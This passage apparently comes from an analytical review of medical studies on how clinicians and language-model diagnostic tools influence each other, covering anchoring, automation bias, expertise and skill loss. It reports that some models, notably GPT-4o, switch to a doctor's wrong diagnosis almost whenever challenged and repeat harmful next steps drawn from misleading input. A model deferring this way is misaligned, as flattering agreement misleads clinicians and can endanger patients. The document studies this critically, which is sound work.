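In the first row, agreement is four times as common when she is right as when she is wrong, so her odds rise from 1.5 to 6. In the second, it is only 1.25 times as common, so her odds rise to 1.9. She can't tell from the screen which row applies.

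### Good hints and bad hints

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied content steering on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They took 61 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and removed the doctors' discussion. They then ran each case 20 times under three conditions on 21 configurations of eight models. (A configuration is a model with a particular setting for how much reasoning it does before answering.)

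In the first condition, the model received only the case. In the second, it also received an expert's list of diagnoses, which included the correct one, and sensible next steps. In the third, the list omitted the correct diagnosis, and the next steps were ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest, many of them harmful. The model was always instructed to analyse the case independently.

With the expert's input, the correct diagnosis appeared in the model's list more often in all 21 configurations, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. With the misleading input, it appeared less often, by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, but there was no drop for Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning.

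Lopez and colleagues also reran GPT-4o on answers that physicians had written in the trial by Everett and colleagues. At least three of the AI's diagnoses matched the physician's in 79.4% of runs that included the physician's answers, compared with 8.3% of runs without them. The steering seen in the trial is therefore unlikely to have been due to chance in a small sample.

### Why the 20-point gain may be an echo

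A program with no medical knowledge could achieve the same gain from expert input, because the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis. Software that copied the whole list would score 100%. A model that found the right diagnosis unaided in 70 of 100 cases would appear to improve by 30 points just by copying.

Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning. Their results for the top-ranked diagnosis are slightly stronger evidence of reasoning. All 21 configurations put the correct diagnosis first more often after expert input, and a program that only copied the expert's list would need some way to choose which entry to put first. But it could have used the order of the list.

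The distinction hardly matters to the doctor in these cases, because she already had the right diagnosis on her list. She needs the AI most when she has missed it. The misleading condition tests this directly, because the doctor's list omits the correct diagnosis. GPT-5 without extra reasoning gave that diagnosis in 75.5% of runs when it received only the case, and in 65.1% when it also received the doctor's incomplete list. Sharing her thoughts first would therefore have kept the doctor from getting the correct diagnosis in roughly one case in ten.

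The doctor might hope to recover it by arguing with the AI. Lopez and colleagues also simulated such arguments. They argued for the right diagnosis when a model had chosen the wrong one, and for a plausible alternative when it had chosen the right one.

| | Switched to the right diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extra reasoning | 86% | 46% |
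| GPT-5 with extra reasoning | 26% to 28% | 6% to 7% |

GPT-4o almost always changed its answer when a doctor disagreed, so the change is almost no evidence that the doctor is right. GPT-5 with extra reasoning rarely changed its answer, even when it was wrong, but it was about four times as likely to do so when the doctor was right as when the doctor was wrong. Doctors might well prefer working with GPT-4o. To interpret either model's answer, they would need to know about this difference, which they can't learn from an accuracy score.

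### Harmful suggestions and how to filter them

Clinicians rated the potential harm of each misleading next step. Lopez and colleagues then counted how many of these 246 steps each model repeated:

| Possible harm to the patient | GPT-4o, in at least one of 20 runs | Average of all configurations, in at least one of 20 runs | Average of all configurations, in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
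| Mild | 89.8% | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 87.9% | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 90.2% | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 77.8% | 32.1% | 5.3% |

A model may suggest a harmful step even without the misleading input, so not all of this repetition is steering. Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 39% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but the misleading input hardly increased its overlap with them, whereas GPT-4o's overlap rose by 34 percentage points.

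Among other remedies, Lopez and colleagues propose a majority vote, in which the hospital would run the model many times on the same case and keep only the suggestions that appear in more than half of the runs. They report that this cuts repetition of the most dangerous steps from 32.1% to 5.3%.

That overstates what a hospital would gain, because the starting figure counts any step that appeared at least once in 20 runs. A step with a 10% chance of appearing in each run has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20, but a doctor who ran the model once would see it only 10% of the time. Voting can also make a common error more common. If a harmful step has a 60% chance of appearing in each run, it will pass the vote about 76% of the time. Voting removed about a fifth of the experts' helpful suggestions as well.

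A simpler remedy is to add a statement of doubt to the doctor's input, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning". Lopez and colleagues tested this in three models, along with an instruction describing the user as inexperienced, and both together. These strategies recovered most or all of the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input, and kept the gain from expert input. On average, the share of moderately harmful steps repeated in more than half of the runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. The results were less reassuring for the most dangerous steps, and GPT-5 repeated more of them at least once under one of the strategies.

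Lopez and colleagues suggest that the software ask doctors to flag their uncertainty. But the doctors who most need an independent answer are those who are confidently wrong, and they won't flag anything. A hospital could instead add the statement of uncertainty to every message automatically, since it did little harm when the doctor's input was good.

More reasoning before the answer reduced the effect of misleading input in some models. It cut GPT-5's loss from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4, but made no consistent difference in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A hospital would therefore have to test the model and setting it uses, and test again after an update.

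### Which order keeps the second opinion independent?

Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow for models whose answers shift easily towards the doctor's. The doctor gets the AI's list of diagnoses before she enters any of her own reasoning. This keeps her reasoning from influencing the AI's answer, but if she reads the list straight away, her own first judgement is no longer independent. She may anchor on the AI's diagnoses, as the cardiologists anchored on the first measurement of the heart.

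The doctor and the model can diagnose a case independently if the software controls what each receives. The doctor records her diagnosis, and the software sends the model only the case. Neither receives the other's answer until both have finished, so the order in which they finish doesn't matter. The software also stores both original lists of diagnoses so that a later synthesis can't overwrite them.

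| | Is the doctor's first judgement independent? | Is the AI's first answer independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor reads the AI's list, then answers | No | Yes |
| Doctor answers, then gives her answers to the AI | Yes | No |
| Doctor and AI answer separately, then compare | Yes | Mostly |

Everett and colleagues didn't test the last arrangement. A few physicians in the second-opinion group broke the rules by pasting in only the case, which is the right procedure for that arrangement, but they were too few for a comparison.

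The main drawback of having doctors answer before they use the AI is the extra time it takes. Physicians in the trial took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds when they used the AI first. Among those who followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds. That is a lot in a ten-minute appointment, and it would be dangerous to hold back a sepsis alert while a doctor typed. Answering first may also lead to worse decisions, since the AI-first group scored higher on final diagnoses and next steps. Part of that difference may be because physicians who answered first steered the AI, so its second opinion leaned towards their own.

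The table has "mostly" because a doctor usually writes the case description as well. If she suspects a lung clot, she is more likely to mention the patient's recent long flight and to leave out a colleague's cold. Software that takes its data from the record could exclude working diagnoses and recent orders, but the model would then lose real information, as the billing study shows. It would probably be less accurate on its own and more useful as a check. The hospital could add the doctor's judgement afterwards, for example with a formula like the one that combined radiologists' probabilities with the AI's.

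When a doctor is sure of a common diagnosis and the treatment is safe, a second opinion influenced by her diagnosis does little harm. Getting separate answers from the doctor and the AI is worth the extra minute when a wrong diagnosis would be dangerous and she would change her plan if the AI disagreed. To catch cases where she is confident but wrong, the hospital could also have the software run the model in the background on the case without her diagnosis, and interrupt her only if the model's leading diagnosis would require a different treatment from hers.

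## Whether training and experience help clinicians reject wrong advice

If software interrupts a doctor with a different diagnosis, she still has to work out whether she or the software is wrong. Hospitals rely on her training and experience for this, and they are expected under European law to promote AI literacy among their staff. The trial that comes closest to testing such literacy is one Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025.

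### Flawed advice for trained physicians

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT.

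The researchers prepared the recommendations, so the physicians' own opinions didn't influence the advice they received. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

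| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it named the correct leading diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. So the physicians probably still got most of those cases right, but far fewer than they would have with sound advice.

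The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the drop may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. In a companion trial with 58 physicians, those using GPT-4o scored 71% and those using conventional online resources scored 43%, according to LUMS, the university where Qazi works. The two trials' scores aren't directly comparable, but a physician who did badly on a flawed case might have done just as badly without ChatGPT.

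### What did the course contribute?

All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial shows that errors persist after training but not whether training reduces them. That depends on how untrained physicians would have done. Three invented results show the range:

| | Error-free advice | Flawed advice | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained physicians in the trial | 85% | 73% | 12 points |
| Untrained, if training protects | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
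| Untrained, if training makes no difference | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Untrained, if training makes physicians more vulnerable | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

The last result is possible because a course on getting good answers from ChatGPT may also lead physicians to consult it more and trust it more. The little evidence on this is discouraging. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies and found one in which knowledge of AI had no effect on clinicians' performance and another in which it made their performance worse. To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take it before or after the test, and give some physicians in each group flawed advice.

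The same team (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) later tested an addition to training in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

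Physicians could therefore still improve after training, and a change to the screen helped somewhat. But the ratings came from three other language models, which may spot errors inserted by a researcher more easily than errors that language models tend to share. A physician who follows the traffic light is also still deferring to software, and may be no better at finding errors herself.

### Earlier experiments with wrong advice

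Three older experiments tested wrong advice on larger or more varied groups. One of them, *Do as AI say* (Gaube and colleagues, 2021), tested 265 clinicians. Jackson and colleagues report that wrong advice lowered the clinicians' performance and that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow it.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

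| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal here, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

Jabbour and colleagues, also in 2023, first measured clinicians' accuracy without AI, so they could tell whether a model made clinicians less accurate or merely failed to help them. Predictions from a deliberately biased model reduced accuracy from that baseline to 61.7%. When the model also showed explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, not a significant improvement, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Clinicians may need to understand a model quite well to tell from an explanation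 that its answer is wrong.

Making a first judgement without the AI may not protect clinicians much from wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which radiologists followed altered AI advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before their own reading and in 33.9% when they saw it afterwards. Explanations reduced both rates, but other evidence on explanations conflicts with this result.

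Wrong advice can also keep a radiologist from using her expertise. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was nothing to find. Readers also spent less time looking at these images. Even a radiologist who could easily recognise a cancer will miss it if she doesn't look at that part of the image.

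### Ear disease: professors and residents

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, recorded what clinicians did when they disagreed with an AI. Thirteen ear, nose and throat doctors in South Korea diagnosed 100 images of eardrums, first alone and then three months later with the AI's answer. For the main diagnosis, they chose between a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. The AI received only the image. The doctor's second diagnosis was final.

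In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The last two rows below are estimates based on the study's counts and the AI's 95% accuracy on these images.

| | 3 professors | 5 senior residents | 5 junior residents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
| Doctor accepted the AI's answer | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% | 79.2% |
| Correct after accepting | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% | 95.9% |
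| Correct after overriding | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% | 31.7% |
| Wrong AI answers that the doctor overrode | about 87% | 74% to 80% | 47% to 64% | about 70% |
| Correct AI answers that the doctor overrode | about 22% | 6% to 10% | 15% to 18% | 14% to 15% |

The 95.9% mainly reflects the AI's accuracy, because a doctor who accepts a very accurate AI's answers will usually be right. The estimates are more informative about judgement. Professors overrode the largest share of the AI's wrong answers, but also the largest share of its correct ones, which suggests they deferred to it less in general. Compared with senior residents, junior residents overrode correct answers more often and wrong answers less often, so they were worse at telling the two apart.

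If the junior residents had accepted every AI answer, they would have been right in at least 211 of their 236 disagreements, rather than the 187 they got right. Professors would have gained only two or three correct diagnoses by doing the same.

The comparison is weak, however, because it included only three professors and only five images that the AI got wrong. The doctors also spent a median of three seconds on each reading, which leaves little time to weigh advice. They may also have changed their minds during the three months for reasons other than the AI's advice. In 33 readings, a doctor who had first given the correct diagnosis switched to a wrong one after seeing that the AI had given the same correct diagnosis.

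### Barrett's oesophagus: did experts resist good advice?

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower gullet that can lead to cancer. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied how 22 endoscopists used AI to look for early cancers and precancerous changes in 96 videos, with tissue samples as the reference standard. For half the videos, the endoscopists answered without AI, then reviewed the video with it and could keep or change their answer.

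The study's counts show how often the four experts and 18 non-experts made each kind of mistake:

| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | 113 of 183 (62%) | 41 of 57 (72%) |
| Gave up a correct answer when the AI was also right | 6 of 457 (1.3%) | 5 of 183 (2.7%) |

Expertise did not visibly protect against wrong advice, but the experts had only 18 opportunities to reject it. Both groups were much more likely to keep a wrong answer despite correct advice than to follow wrong advice, so by this measure automation neglect was a bigger problem than automation bias.

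Roser and colleagues emphasise the last row, reporting that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct decision when the AI's advice was also correct (p = 0.042). They attribute this to distrust of algorithms. The p-value is consistent with a comparison of changed answers only, in which 5 of the experts' 21 changes were from right to wrong, compared with 6 of the non-experts' 76. Among all cases in which the endoscopist and the AI were both initially right, the difference could easily be due to chance.

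Distrust also doesn't explain these 11 cases well. If the endoscopist and the AI were both right at first, they presumably agreed, so she had no advice to resist. She may just have reconsidered when she watched the video again, as the ear doctors seem to have done.

### Ten decisions about autism

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software called ADIS, which highlights sentences in a child's records that match the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggests a diagnosis. It uses what earlier clinicians wrote, but not the current user's opinion. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each decided whether to refer four children for an autism evaluation, using ADIS for two of the children and not for the other two.

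When ADIS was wrong, participants who had not completed their medical training made the right decision in none of four cases, while those who had completed it did so in four of six (67%). When ADIS was right, trainees made the right decision more often than participants who had completed their training (69% compared with 56%).

The preprint presents this as evidence that trainees rely too much on AI and that experienced clinicians are sceptical, sometimes excessively. That may be true, but ten decisions are too few to establish it. In one of the two cases with wrong advice, the researchers had also mistakenly left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. Both trainees who saw that case with ADIS decided wrongly. Without ADIS, three of four trainees got it right, but neither of the two fully trained clinicians did.

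### Why do studies of expertise disagree?

Expertise was the factor that researchers had studied most often in the review by Jackson and colleagues. The results varied widely:

| What researchers compared | Results |
|---|---|
| Improvement in performance with AI | Similar for experts and non-experts in nine studies, larger for non-experts in six, larger for experts in two |
| Agreement with the AI | Experts agreed less often in four studies, no clear relationship in seven |
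| Trust in the AI or its perceived usefulness | Lower among experts in four studies, no relationship in one |
| Following wrong advice | Experts did so less often in two studies |

Only the two studies in the last row directly concern the ability to reject wrong advice. Some newer or smaller experiments had similar results. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 residents on written breast-imaging cases, and those with more advanced training had much lower odds of automation bias. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students and the least experienced physicians followed wrong suggestions most often, but were also most likely to ignore correct ones.

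Jackson and colleagues offer a sensible explanation for the mixed results on performance. Experts tend to accept less advice, and whether that helps depends on how accurate they are compared with the AI. An expert who is right more often than the AI benefits from ignoring most of the advice that contradicts her. If the AI is much more accurate, ignoring its advice makes her miss correct diagnoses, as may have happened in the Barrett's study. A hospital therefore can't assume that its most senior staff will make the best use of every product.

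### Can clinicians lose skills they already have?

Experience protects clinicians against wrong advice only while they keep the skills they gained. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI marks possible *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The study included only colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

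Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The difference (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Medical Economics describes this kind of erosion as already documented among endoscopists.

The study cannot establish that, because it compared two periods, and other changes between them, such as in the mix of patients, could have affected detection. Critics also pointed out that the centres performed many more colonoscopies after the AI was introduced, which could have left endoscopists tired or hurried.

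Even if the AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. An endoscopist used to seeing a marker on the screen may search less carefully without it, and could recover once she remembers that nothing will prompt her. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning endoscopists to work with or without AI for a year, then having all of them work without it for several weeks. If detection recovered quickly, the problem would be attention, and a hospital could address it with regular sessions without AI.

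In a similar comparison in the Barrett's study, endoscopists first used the AI and then reviewed the same videos without it. Their confidence fell but their accuracy didn't. This is weak evidence about skill loss, because they had just seen the AI's answer for each video.

Trainees may face a different risk, which is failing to acquire a skill in the first place. The Polish endoscopists were already experienced, so their results can't show how large that risk is.

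### Four kinds of competence

"Training and experience" covers at least four things that a clinician needs in order to reject wrong advice. For the radiologist whose AI marks a spot on a chest X-ray, they would be:

| Competence | What it means for her | Do these studies test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | She can tell an old scar from a tumour | Partly, by comparing senior and junior clinicians |
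| Knowledge of the tool's limits | She knows that this AI often marks scars as tumours | The second Pakistani trial tests accuracy information on the screen, but neither trial tests the course |
| Practice in handling disagreement | She has rehearsed what to check before dismissing a mark | No |
| Authority to act | She can leave the mark out of her report without fear of punishment | No |

Seniority is a rough measure of clinical knowledge. Professors are also more confident and used to making the final decision, and either could lead them to override the AI more often, whether or not it is wrong. To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers could test clinicians on similar cases without AI and compare those with similar scores.

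The 20-hour course taught the general limits of language models. A doctor who knows that ChatGPT can invent plausible findings has a reason to check its answers, but she doesn't know where a particular product tends to fail. The courses for retinal photographers and for nurses who scan hearts taught them to take good images, which wouldn't help them judge a diagnosis.

To practise handling disagreement with an AI, clinicians would work through cases in which it is sometimes wrong and learn the correct answer afterwards. Roser and colleagues recommend simulations of this kind that include examples of common failures, but didn't test them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's limits and then did an exercise with a chatbot. Feedback alone may not be enough, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that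 physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

Participants in an experiment can enter any answer without being ranked by a manager or sued by a patient, so their authority to reject advice is hardly an issue. A clinician who has to worry about a manager's ranking, as at Penda, or a lawsuit may recognise that the advice is wrong and still follow it, and more training on AI wouldn't change her decision.

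A hospital could find out which competence its staff lack by testing them on stored cases from its own software, including some that the software got wrong. It should count both the wrong answers they accept and the correct ones they override, because staff could pass a test made up only of errors by rejecting everything. If they do well on the test but rarely override the same errors in practice, the hospital should look at their workload and at what happens to people who disagree with the software.
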